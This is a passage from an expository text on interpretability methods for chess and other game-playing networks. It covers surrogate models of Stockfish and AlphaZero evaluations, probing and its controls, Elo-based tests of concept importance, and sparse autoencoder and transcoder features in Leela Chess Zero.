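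Pálsson and Björnsson also fitted the scores using piece counts, some of the hand-written terms, and simpler facts about the position, such as whether a side has connected rooks. They left out the material and imbalance terms, which would have counted the pieces a second time. Other things being equal, the network gave a side a higher score for having two bishops, connected rooks or control of an open file, and for facing an opponent with doubled pawns.

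### Game phases and the first hidden layer

The network switches between eight sets of later layers, so a single formula averages over eight different calculations. The researchers therefore fitted the piece values again, separately for four phases of the game. In both functions, the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the board emptied. This agrees with chess experience, since one extra pawn often decides an endgame.

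They also fitted linear probes to predict the hand-written terms, one set from the input features and another from the output of the first hidden layer. If a term is easier to predict from the hidden layer than from the input features, the network has begun to compute it.

Every term became easier to predict after the first layer. The r² for winnability more than quadrupled from its value at the input, while the r² for space hardly rose. Material was the easiest term to predict from the hidden layer, and king safety and threats were the hardest.

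Separate probes for the eight ranges of piece counts showed that material was easy to predict throughout, while passed pawns and winnability became easier to predict as pieces left the board. King safety and threats were somewhat easier to predict in the early phases and again with five to eight pieces left. A high r² from any probe shows only that the information is available. Pálsson and Björnsson studied in 2024 how far a high r² also indicates that the information is important.

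### Positions where the two evaluations disagree

Averages give little idea of what the network has learned that the hand-written terms leave out, so the researchers searched their sample for positions where the two functions gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. They then examined these positions by hand.

In one of them, White has a king on g1, a rook on a3, a knight on e4 and pawns on b2, d5, g5 and h6. Black has a king on g8, rooks on b8 and d7, and pawns on d4, d6, f4, g6 and h7. By the usual count, White is three points behind. But the knight can jump to f6, where it attacks the king and the rook on d7 at once. Taking the rook would put White two points ahead. The network's static score favors White, while the hand-written function would need a search to find the fork.

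Another position is a pawn race. White has a king on g6 and pawns on g2 and h6, and Black has a king on c7 and a pawn on b3, with Black to move. The pawns on b3 and h6 are each two moves from promotion, but Black promotes first. The new queen on b1 gives check along the diagonal to g6, so White has to respond to the check instead of promoting. Unlike the hand-written function, the network correctly scores the position as better for Black, although White has more pawns.

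In two more examples, both about king safety, the hand-written function's score favors the attacker, mainly because of its king-safety term. The network's score slightly favors the defender, which Pálsson and Björnsson consider correct. They think the network takes king safety into account but measures it differently and better.

McGrath and colleagues found signs of a one-move look-ahead in AlphaZero's network and suggested that learning move priors had encouraged it. Stockfish's network has no move priors, so it must have learned tactics another way, probably by training to match scores produced by search.

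The examples are persuasive, but the researchers selected them by hand and don't report how often the network was right when the two functions disagreed. The network might also score the first position in White's favor for some reason other than the fork. One could test this by moving the black king to f8, where the knight's jump no longer gives check, and comparing the static scores of the two positions.

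### Choices that change the weights

The sample of positions affects the weights because strong players rarely give up a knight for nothing. When one side is a knight down in their games, it often has an attack or some extra pawns in return. A formula that counts only pieces leaves out the attack, so it undervalues the knight. Adding positions from weaker players' games reduces this bias, but the weights then describe the network's behavior on a different kind of chess.

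The fitted weights also depend on how error is measured. Minimizing squared errors gives the most influence to the positions that the formula predicts worst. McGrath and colleagues found that this made the piece weights consistently too low, so they minimized absolute errors instead. In the Stockfish study, squared errors also gave slightly lower piece values but did not change the result of the comparison between the two functions.

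The choice between centipawns and expected results affects which positions influence the fit most. In centipawns, a few hopelessly lost positions can dominate both the fit and r². On a scale of expected results, all such positions have values near −1 or 1, so balanced positions count for more. Fitting a plain weighted sum to expected results will underestimate the queen's value, as the tanh example showed.

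Something similar may explain the low values for rooks and queens in the last row of the table of piece values. Tang and colleagues suspect that the cause is how Stockfish's scores relate to the chance of winning. They argue that once a side has lost a knight or bishop, losing more material changes the expected result less and less. This explanation only works if the scores level off as the advantage grows, because multiplying all scores by a constant would not change the ratios between piece values. They didn't test this, but one could by fitting a tanh formula to the same scores.

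Fitting a separate formula for each phase of the game is usually worthwhile with an NNUE, although each fit then has a smaller sample.

### The unexplained half

A low r² can have causes other than unfamiliar chess knowledge. The network may combine the same thirteen terms in ways that a weighted sum can't express, for example by giving mobility more weight when the enemy king is exposed. One can check this by fitting a more flexible model, such as a large set of decision trees, to the same terms. If r² rises sharply on the test positions, the terms contained the information but the weighted sum was too simple. If it barely rises, the network is using something that the terms don't measure, such as the fork on f6, or it is making errors.

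The largest prediction errors are often informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst errors of a probe that predicted Stockfish 8's score from AlphaZero's hidden activations. In twelve of these positions, the prediction was too favorable to White, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so it would help for its network to account for the capture.

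Finding better terms is harder. Sandmann and colleagues note that no readable Stockfish evaluation has replaced the hand-written one. Language models might suggest new concepts. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) had eight of them explain in words why an engine preferred one move to another, then measured how well the concepts in their explanations separated good positions from bad ones. A method called BinProp raised the score of Anthropic's Fable 5 from 3.1% to 29.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 6.2% to 20.5%. The paper doesn't claim that these concepts match the engine's internal reasoning. Adding them to a surrogate model would show whether they explain any more of the engine's scores.

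A small weight is weak evidence that a network ignores a concept. The network may measure the concept differently from the formula, as it seems to do with king safety. If terms in the formula are correlated, the fit can also divide the weight between them arbitrarily. In the formula fitted to AlphaZero's scores, imbalance received a small negative weight, but the formula also contained material, which depends on many of the same pieces. The negative weight therefore does not show that the network scores a position lower for having a pair of bishops.

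Rare concepts are also easy to miss, because a feature that matters a lot when it occurs can still explain little of the variance in the scores. A feature worth 200 centipawns that occurs in 1% of positions contributes 200² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 396 to the variance, while a feature worth only 50 centipawns that occurs in half of all positions contributes 625.

### The value of a piece on a square

Piece counts don't record where the pieces stand. In *On The Value of Chess Squares*, Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to give a value to any combination of color, piece and square, such as a white knight on f5. They had Stockfish score the positions from more than 2,000 grandmaster games and assigned each position's score to every piece in it. They mapped the values by square for knights, bishops and pawns.

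Some of the results match familiar advice. White knights do worst on a1 and h1, and pawns gain value after they cross the fourth rank. A less familiar result is that advanced pawns are more dangerous on the king's side than on the queen's side.

These values are averages over positions and don't measure what each piece contributes. If a position scores +80, the knight on f5 and the pawn on a2 both receive +80. The network's input is a single piece and its square, so its best prediction is the average score of positions with that piece on that square. In a separate set of Magnus Carlsen's games, most positions with a white knight on f5 favored White, but players who already stand better may find it easier to get a knight there. Likewise, players may push their kingside pawns mostly when they already have a promising attack.

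Fitting a weighted sum with one term for each piece on each square would reduce this problem, because it estimates all the weights together. The weight for a knight on f5 would then reflect only the part of the score that the other pieces don't account for.

Tang and colleagues retrained Gupta's design on the effect of removing each piece. The network's average error fell from 78 to 65 centipawns once it had a description of the whole board. An extra layer or more detailed coordinates changed the error by less than one centipawn, so the original design was limited by missing information rather than by its size. The description still omits whose turn it is, which affects the score of every position.

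Removal values also need careful interpretation. In one opening position, the improved network gave White's pawns on a2 and h2 much lower values than White's other pawns. According to the researchers, this is because removing either pawn opens a file for the rook behind it, which partly offsets the loss.

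## Testing whether a network represents a named concept

A surrogate model relates a network's scores to human concepts without looking inside the network. Even if the surrogate gives king safety a small weight, the network may compute it in a hidden layer and combine it with other information before the output. A probe tests whether king safety can be predicted from the numbers in that layer. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information, but games are a good setting for testing this, because a network should lose more often without information that is important to its play.

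### Training a probe

1. Define the concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. For a yes-or-no concept, such as having a pair of bishops, the number is 1 or 0.
2. Collect positions, remove duplicates, and set some aside for testing. For a yes-or-no concept, take equal numbers of both kinds, so that guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.
3. Run the network on every position and record the layer's activations, which are the outputs of its neurons.
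4. Fit the probe and leave the network's own weights unchanged. A linear probe predicts the concept as

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

where each z is an activation and each w is a weight that the probe learns. For a yes-or-no concept, a logistic function turns the total into a probability.

5. Measure the probe's success on the test positions. For numerical concepts the usual measure is r². For yes-or-no concepts, 2 × accuracy − 1 gives a similar scale, on which guessing scores 0 and an accuracy of 85% scores 0.70.
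6. Repeat the procedure for other layers and for the controls below.

A layer of a large network can have thousands of activations, so even a linear probe can fit chance patterns in the training positions. Penalizing the size of the probe's weights reduces this risk. One common penalty sets most of the weights to exactly zero, which makes the probe "sparse".

Researchers disagree about whether probes should be linear. Suppose each side has one bishop, and two activations record, as 1 or 0, whether White's bishop and Black's bishop stand on light squares. The bishops are on opposite colors when exactly one of these activations is 1. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, so it can miss information that the network contains. A small neural network used as a probe can get all four right, but it would succeed even if the game network never compared the two bishops,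 because the probe can make the comparison itself.

### What the controls rule out

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Probe on the raw input | The concept was already easy to read from the board |
| Probe on an untrained network | Random mixing of the inputs makes the concept readable, without any learning |
| Probe trained to predict random numbers | The probe is flexible enough to fit any target |
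| Probe on boards with the cells rearranged | The probe relies on combinations of pieces that have no meaning in the game |

The first control matters because a hidden layer can't contain any information about the position that the input lacks. The network can only rearrange that information or lose some of it, so the test is whether a simple probe does better on the layer than on the input.

The second control is necessary because, as Pálsson points out, probes often do very well on untrained networks. How well they do depends on the network's design, since convolutional networks, which combine each square with its neighbors, preserve the structure of the board better than fully connected ones.

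None of the controls in the table rules out the possibility that a probe detects a feature correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself. For example, a probe for king safety might detect whether the king has castled, and it would still do well on new positions if the two usually go together.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues ran the largest set of probes on a chess network for *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, counting separate versions for each side and for the middlegame and endgame. They programmed another 116, including forks, pins and passed pawns. They chose Stockfish 8 because chess writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the old engine's strength doesn't matter because its terms are used only to measure positions.

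AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, each ending in 16,384 activations, or 256 for every square. For each concept, McGrath and colleagues fitted a sparse linear probe to every block at many points during the network's million training steps. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions, drawn from 100,000 human games, and compared the results with those from probes on the raw input and on random targets.

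"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" displays the results as "what-when-where" plots. Each plot shows the probe's score for one concept by training step and block. The plots start with the network's random initial weights, so they include the untrained control. The positions and fitting procedure stay the same throughout, so any change in the score must come from the network's activations.

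| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | Hard to predict before 16,000 steps; r² above 0.75 after ten blocks from 64,000 steps |
| Threat of mate in one by the opponent | Accuracy rises all the way through the trained network |
| Threats, imbalance and Stockfish's material term | Accuracy peaks in an early block, then falls sharply |
| Number of pieces | Easy to predict everywhere, including from the input |
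| Number of pawns on the same color as one's own bishop | Low accuracy even at its best |

The result for mate threats is one sign of the network's one-move look-ahead. Accuracy on threats rises gradually partly because each convolution passes information only between neighboring squares, so a long bishop move takes several blocks to compute. Accuracy in the third row may fall because the network uses these concepts in an intermediate step and then discards them, or because it stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read. In either case, a probe of only the last block would have missed them.

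A low score may also result from a limitation of the probe. Suppose 64 activations, one per square, record whether the opponent's queen can be captured there. A sparse probe may give weight only to the squares where this happens most often and miss captures on the others, even though the network represents the concept perfectly.

At about 32,000 training steps, many concepts started to become easier to predict, and several of them began to influence the surrogate model of AlphaZero's value. The move priors also changed quickly. The four most common replies to White's opening move e4 (king's pawn two squares forward) together had 20% of the prior at the start and about 80% by 60,000 steps. This timing is consistent with the network using the concepts, but a general improvement in the network could also have produced all three changes.

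A second training run gave very similar plots. The network's move preferences in the opening varied more between runs. In one standard Ruy Lopez position, two of four training runs gave about 90% of the prior to a knight move, and the other two gave almost as much to a pawn move. Similar probe results are therefore compatible with quite different move choices.

Probes can find only the concepts that someone thought of testing, so McGrath and colleagues also looked for patterns without using labels. They approximated the 256 activations at each square by a sum of 36 fixed patterns:

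z ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆

No pattern f or weight ω can be negative. Coloring each square by the weight of one pattern gives a map of where that pattern is active. One map from the first block shows diagonal moves of up to three squares. Another, from the third block, appears to show how many enemy pieces can move to each square. A third map seems to mark good moves, including the capture of an undefended queen.

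The 20 blocks have 36 patterns each, 720 in total, and most of those in the later blocks remain unexplained. Interpreting the maps also requires assuming that the activations at a square describe that square, which the network's design encourages but doesn't guarantee.

Few groups could repeat the whole study. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) estimates that AlphaZero's training took 44 million self-play games.

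### When a probe's accuracy falls

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess without search. They probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, such as control of the center and knight outposts. Probe accuracy fell from about 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". The AlphaZero results suggest a simpler explanation, that the network has already used these concepts and no longer has to keep them in a readable form.

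The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start. Experts labeled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. With the best method, the accuracy of probes trained on ordinary chess fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts. Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall drop as 10–20% and attribute it to memorized patterns. Their results show drops of between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points, which may have occurred because the probes were trained only on ordinary chess. Probes trained only on Chess960 did no better overall, but 240 positions are very few for training probes on a layer with 1,024 dimensions. The network plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, so something in it fails to transfer, but these probes can't establish that it is the concepts.

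A falling score doesn't even show that the information has gone. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) demonstrates this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder compressed the 768 numbers describing a chess position into 32 and rebuilt the position with 99.7% accuracy. The reconstruction depends entirely on those 32 numbers, so they must contain any information that a probe can read from the reconstruction.

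During an autoencoder's training, researchers probed its compressed layer and its reconstruction for two simple facts: whether White has a queen, and whether White's queen is on its starting square. The linear probe's accuracy rose or stayed at 100% in the reconstruction. In the compressed layer it peaked and then declined, even though the information still reached the reconstruction. A probe with two small hidden layers followed the true trend much better.

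Pálsson and Björnsson call the experiment somewhat contrived. An autoencoder has to preserve the whole position, whereas an evaluation network can discard whatever doesn't help it evaluate the position. Even so, a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that a concept is absent, especially in a small network such as an NNUE, which probably has to compress its concepts.

### Positions that require the concept

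One way to test whether a program can use a concept is to give it positions that it will lose unless it uses that concept. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined such tests with probes in the connection game Hex. They studied an AlphaZero-style program on a 9 × 9 board at 21 points in its training. Seven of their nine concepts were useful patterns, such as the bridge. The other two were kinds of cell that a player should never fill, including the dead cell, which can't affect the result whoever fills it.

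For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards. The negative examples had the same number of stones as the positive ones, but with the stones that formed the pattern scattered, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting stones. As a control, the researchers rearranged the cells in the same way on every board, which preserved the information but destroyed the connections between neighbors. They called the difference in probe accuracy between the real and rearranged boards "selectivity".

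The trained network encoded most of the concepts with high selectivity, but not ladders, which are sequences of forced moves along an edge. Probes detected ladders easily even on the rearranged boards, perhaps because ladders can occur in only a few places. Without the rearranged boards as a control, ladders would have looked like one of the network's best-learned concepts.

The best layer for probing depended on how close the pattern was to deciding the game. Probes did best in the final layers when completing the pattern would win at once, and in the middle layers when the same pattern stood unconnected in the middle of the board. Lovering and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that immediate wins require information from the whole board or that they affect the choice of move more directly.

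The playing tests used 100 boards per concept. In a bridge test, the program's stones form a winning chain except for one bridge. The opponent plays into one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the program has to take the other. The opponent's own chain is nearly complete, so any other reply loses. This threat is necessary because AlphaZero's training doesn't reward quick wins. In one won position without such a threat, the program took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations, and a simpler test might have counted these as failures.

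By the end of training, the program could use all seven useful patterns to win. It did less well in tests of which cells to avoid, making pointless moves in 25% of them. Such moves may not affect the result when the game is already decided.

The program began to pass the tests about halfway through training, first with search and later with the move priors alone. Its test results also began to improve before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search finds the concepts first and that the network learns them later, as it is trained to predict the moves search selects.

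"Discovers" may be too strong a word, because the correct reply in the bridge test wins the game immediately, so a search can find it by trying moves, without recognising bridges in general. The researchers acknowledge that a program could pass every test for the useful patterns just by interrupting the opponent's nearly finished chain. They also didn't test whether failing to detect a pattern on a particular board leads to a mistake on that board. The results do show that the program could find the right moves before a linear probe could read the patterns well, so good play in a test position doesn't prove that the network represents the concept.

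### From readable to used

Pálsson and Björnsson tested the importance of concepts more directly by retraining the network of Stockfish 15.1. For each of six concepts, they trained a network without any of the positions where the concept occurred. Each network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions. They measured the concept's importance by the Elo points its network lost.

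| Concept missing from the training positions | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colors | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The researchers included the last concept because they expected it to be irrelevant, and its loss is within the margin of error.

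They then trained linear probes, decision trees and small neural networks on the network's second-layer activations for a million positions from online games. The table shows how strongly three measures correlated with the Elo loss.

| Probe | Accuracy on the normal network | Fall in accuracy when the concept is missing from training | Advantage over an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
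| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Probe accuracy alone was an unreliable guide to how much a concept mattered. The probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, but the bishop pair was worth about twice as many Elo points. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network didn't help, because that control only shows whether training made a concept easier to detect.

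These correlations are based on only six concepts, so a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The linear probe's 0.69 is not significant. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.28 to 0.96 for the 0.69 and 0.43 to 0.99 for the 0.92. The 0.92 is also the highest of nine correlations, so it is probably somewhat of an overestimate.

Pálsson and Björnsson also used the probe results to predict each concept's Elo loss, using data from the other five concepts. The average error was 9.6 points with the linear probe's accuracy and 3.7 with the fall in the neural probe's accuracy. Guessing the average loss of the other five concepts would give an error of about 10.2, so the linear probe's accuracy barely improved the predictions.

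The better measure has a practical drawback: it requires a retrained network, and anyone who has one can measure the Elo loss directly by playing games. The two measurements may also agree partly because leaving out certain positions damages the network in general, which could weaken its play and lower the probe's accuracy.

Leaving out positions doesn't fully remove a concept either. The network trained without positions where only one side had a queen still valued the queen only about half a pawn lower than normal, so it must have learned most of the queen's value from other positions. The loss of 31.6 points therefore measures the value of those training examples and greatly understates what the network would lose if it ignored queens. The researchers acknowledge that the loss could also reflect other knowledge the network would have learned from those positions.

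### Changing the activations

A more direct test changes the activations of a trained network. In amnesic probing, a method from language research that Pálsson describes, researchers remove the information that a linear probe uses and check how the output changes. Later layers can sometimes recover some of this information, because the method removes only the linear part. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) evaluates a related method that uses probes to modify the hidden state of a transformer trained on sequences of chess moves.

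McGrath and colleagues warn that such edits may produce activations unlike any the network normally computes, so the later layers may return nonsense. The drawback of changing the board instead is that one change usually affects several concepts. If an enemy piece pins a queen to its king, for example, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check. A useful control for activation edits is to make equally large changes in random directions. If these alter the score just as much, the experiment shows only that the network is sensitive to disturbance.

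## Finding and picturing the features inside a deep network

To find concepts they did not think to probe for, researchers look for patterns in a network's activations and then name them, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. Newer methods split the activations into many thousands of features, each ideally with a single meaning. Most experiments with these features measure move probabilities, so they provide less evidence about how a network arrives at its value estimate.

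### Activation maps

The simplest picture of a hidden layer is an activation map, which shades each square according to the activations there. Convolutional networks are well suited to this because each channel is a grid with one number per square. *Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse Above World Champion Level* (Czech, Willig and colleagues, 2019) includes an early set of maps for the program CrazyAra. CrazyAra plays Crazyhouse, a form of chess in which players can drop the pieces they capture back on the board as their own. In the first layer's maps, both sides' pawn formations are still recognisable. By the last shared layer, the maps have strong contrasts but no longer look like the position.

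Czech and colleagues also drew a map for each output of CrazyAra, which computes its value from four channels and its move priors from eight. They added up each output's channels square by square and laid the totals over the board. The map for the priors mostly highlights squares where the network suggests moving or dropping a piece. The value map is harder to interpret because the network multiplies every number in the four channels by separate weights before it computes the value. The researchers treat darker squares on this map as more important, but a dark square may raise the value, lower it or barely affect it.

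The number on a square may not describe that square. When the researchers gave the priors only two channels, as in AlphaGo Zero, the network stored other information, such as which piece to drop, on queen's-side squares that were rarely needed. Training became unstable when play reached those squares, and the priors needed at least eight channels.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) describes something similar in Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. The researchers examined the weights of the two outputs and found that the network uses the top edge of the board to store information about passing. It stores information about the value in two checkerboard patterns, one that raises the value and one that lowers it. From the weights, they predicted that the network would be more likely to pass in one orientation of a position than in the other three, although the rules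 of Go treat all four alike. The probability of passing was two to three times as high in that orientation.

The same study linked one channel to ladders, in which each move by the attacker forces a reply until the defender runs into the edge of the board and loses the stones. A defending stone in the ladder's path lets the defender escape. Across 50 pairs of boards, the network gave the attacking move a typical probability of 39.7% without such a stone and 3.4% with it. The researchers then copied channel 118's activations in the first five layers from the boards with the stone to the boards without it. This produced 79.9% of the full effect on the logarithm of the probability, equivalent to a fall from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. These figures apply to ladders in one direction only, because the network handles each direction separately.

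### Why one neuron can respond to several things

Few neurons are as easy to interpret as channel 118. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of activations.

Suppose two neurons, whose outputs can be negative, have to represent three features.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
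| Enemy queen under attack | 1 | 0 |
| Own king in check | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pawn about to promote | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 2 rises for a check and falls for a pawn about to promote, so a collection of its most extreme positions would mix two unrelated features. The features are still easy to tell apart. Multiplying each neuron's output by the number in a feature's row and adding the results measures that feature. If only the queen is under attack, this gives 1 for the queen and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and setting negative results to zero removes those two. If the queen is under attack and the king is also in check, both features measure only 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as few features occur together, which is true of most chess tactics.

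### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these combinations from the activations. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained such autoencoders on the sixth layer of a chess network and an Othello network. They approximate the activations x as

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ + b

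Each d is the direction for one feature, like a row of the table above, and each f is the strength of that feature, which is zero or positive. The constant b is the same for every position. The set of directions, often called a dictionary, usually has many more entries than x has numbers, but only a few features are active at once.

Training minimises a loss that *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) gives for an Othello network:

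‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x̂ is the autoencoder's approximation. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises active features, so a larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse approximation. The second term also makes the active features too weak. If x lies exactly along one direction with a strength of 3 and λ is 1, the loss is lowest when the feature has a strength of 2.5.

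Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained a variant on pairs of search lines.

### Transcoders and sparse attention

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not the calculation that produced them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) approximates these calculations in BT4, one of Leela Chess Zero's networks. BT4 is a transformer that keeps a list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in 15 layers. Each layer has an attention module, which passes information between squares, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each square separately.

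A transcoder imitates an MLP. It takes the MLP's input x for one square and predicts its output y:

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The matrix W_E measures how strongly each feature is present. TopK keeps the K largest results and sets the rest to zero, which limits the number of active features without penalizing their strength. Each column of W_D is the direction that one feature adds to the output.

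To imitate attention, the researchers used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. The strength of a Lorsa feature on square i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

where the sum runs over all 64 squares. The weight Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that square i gives to square j:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K are the activations of all the squares multiplied by two learned matrices, and d is the number of columns in each result. The softmax function makes the shares for each square add up to 1. The product w · xⱼ reduces the 1,024 numbers on square j to one, which measures how much that square can contribute to the feature. The feature then adds its direction, multiplied by zᵢ, to square i.

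Each term of the sum is the contribution of one square. If 80% of h7's attention goes to a bishop on d3, and d3 has a value of 5 while all other squares have 0, the feature's strength on h7 is 4 and all of it comes from d3. The shares of attention alone can mislead, because a square with a large share contributes nothing if its value is zero.

Lin and colleagues trained 16,384 transcoder features and 16,384 Lorsa features for each layer, 491,520 in all, and allowed 30 of each kind to be active on a square. They used 800 million squares, equivalent to 12.5 million positions, from games on the website Lichess. The features therefore describe how the network processes positions from human play, although the network learned from self-play.

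### Drawing a feature

A feature in a dictionary starts out as an unlabeled number. Researchers usually picture it by finding the squares and positions where it is strongest.

1. Run the network and the dictionary on a large sample of positions that played no part in training the dictionary.
2. Record the feature's strength on every square.
3. Draw the positions with the highest values and shade the active squares. Use only one position per game, since neighboring positions look alike whatever the feature means.
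4. For a Lorsa feature, also draw arrows to the squares that contribute most to its strength.
5. Write a description, then check it on positions where the feature is only moderately active. The strongest examples may belong to one special case of a broader pattern.

The alternative is feature visualisation in the narrow sense, which builds an artificial input to activate the feature. A similar search can look for positions that maximise the network's output.

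Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained transcoders on Maia-3, a transformer that predicts human moves and, like BT4, treats each square separately. They found that some features make no sense from a list of positions but become clear when the active square is shaded. Their transcoders cover the fourth and fifth layers and are "cross-layer", so a feature in the fourth layer can also help predict the fifth layer's output.

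The dictionary has 8,192 features in no particular order, so the researchers took the first 20 from each layer as a roughly unbiased sample. Their descriptions include an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, a square where a knight could give check, and a square for blocking an enemy pawn. They described 38 of the 40 features and marked six of these (16%) "Not interpretable". Because the sample is small, the true share in these layers could be from about 7% to 30%.

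Some of the remaining descriptions are also weak. One feature responds to "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", a mixture that a dictionary is supposed to separate. The researchers chose these two layers because early tests suggested they were the easiest to interpret, so other layers may well be worse. Monroe and colleagues call their results preliminary.

They also drew the network's attention, which is the sum of two parts. One compares the contents of the squares, and the other, which they call geometric attention bias, adds patterns such as the moves of a piece. For a given square, the geometric part was similar in different positions, with an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.23 for the content part. A picture of the geometric part alone can therefore look like a diagram of rook moves but show little about the position on the board.

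### Ratings and rule tests

To find out whether dictionary features are easier to understand than neurons, Lin and colleagues had three chess players rate both on a scale from 1 to 5. Two players had Elo ratings above 2000 and one had a rating above 1000.

| Type of feature | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder feature | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa feature | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neuron | 2.05 | 1.45 |

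Consistency measures how much the active squares seem to have in common. The players saw the Lorsa features without the arrows so that they couldn't tell them from the other types, which may have lowered these features' ratings. The large gap between transcoder features and neurons is good evidence that the method separates patterns the neurons mix together. But people can see a common theme that isn't there, and a consistent feature may have no effect on the network's output.

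Chess allows stricter tests because a program can check many descriptions automatically. The researchers selected some features, wrote a rule for each, and calculated two percentages. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares on which the feature is active. They ignored activations below 10% of the feature's maximum.

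| Layer (0–14) | Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Square of an enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | Enemy piece that one's own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 5 | Queen that can be exchanged for the enemy queen | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| 3 | Rook or queen that will be lost after a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| 7 | Square of the same color as one's own king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
| 14 | Starting square of the network's favorite move | 88.0% | 1.7% |
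| 14 | Destination of the network's favorite move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| 14 | Any square, if the predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| 14 | Any square, if the predicted value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

Each precision should be compared with that of a feature active at random. Such a feature would score 50% on the rule about squares of the same color as the king's, because half of all squares fit it. Only one square in 64 is the start of the favorite move, so 88.0% on that rule is much more impressive. The 71.5% for a rook or queen lost after a check is also impressive, because such positions are rare.

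Low recall means the description is broader than the feature. The feature for starting squares misses more than 98% of them, so calling it "the starting-square feature" would be a mistake. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which the dictionary divides one human concept among several narrower features. If they are right, combining all the features with the same description should raise recall without lowering precision much. Otherwise, the feature probably detects something more specific that nobody has described.

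The network may also use a different concept from the one in the rule. An expert Go player commenting on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* warns against expecting a network to count liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. The player expects it to estimate how many moves a capture would really take, which can differ from the number of liberties. If so, a rule based on counting liberties would give poor results even for a network that judged captures well.

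### Features that go with high and low values

The last two rows of the table relate most directly to evaluation. One feature tends to be active when the network predicts that the player to move is almost certain to win, the other when it predicts that this player is almost certain to lose. About 10.1% of the squares where the high-value feature is active belong to positions with a predicted value of 0.8 or less. The feature is inactive on 58.4% of the squares in positions with a predicted value above 0.8.

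Both features correlate with the network's own output, but these percentages don't show that either one causes the value. A winning position usually has other striking properties, such as a large lead in material, and the feature might detect one of those. It might also affect only the move priors, for example by favoring safe moves once the game is nearly won. Such a feature can arise even in a network without a value output. The same Go player describes a small network that was trained only to predict human moves but learned something very like predicted territory, which decides the winner in Go.

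An intervention could separate these possibilities. Researchers would switch off only the high-value feature, on every square where it is active, and record the network's probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. They would then add the feature to balanced positions. If the predicted value falls when the feature is removed and rises when it is added, and random features of equal strength have much less effect, the value output depends on the feature. Lin and colleagues do not report this test because they analysed only the part of the network that produces the move priors.

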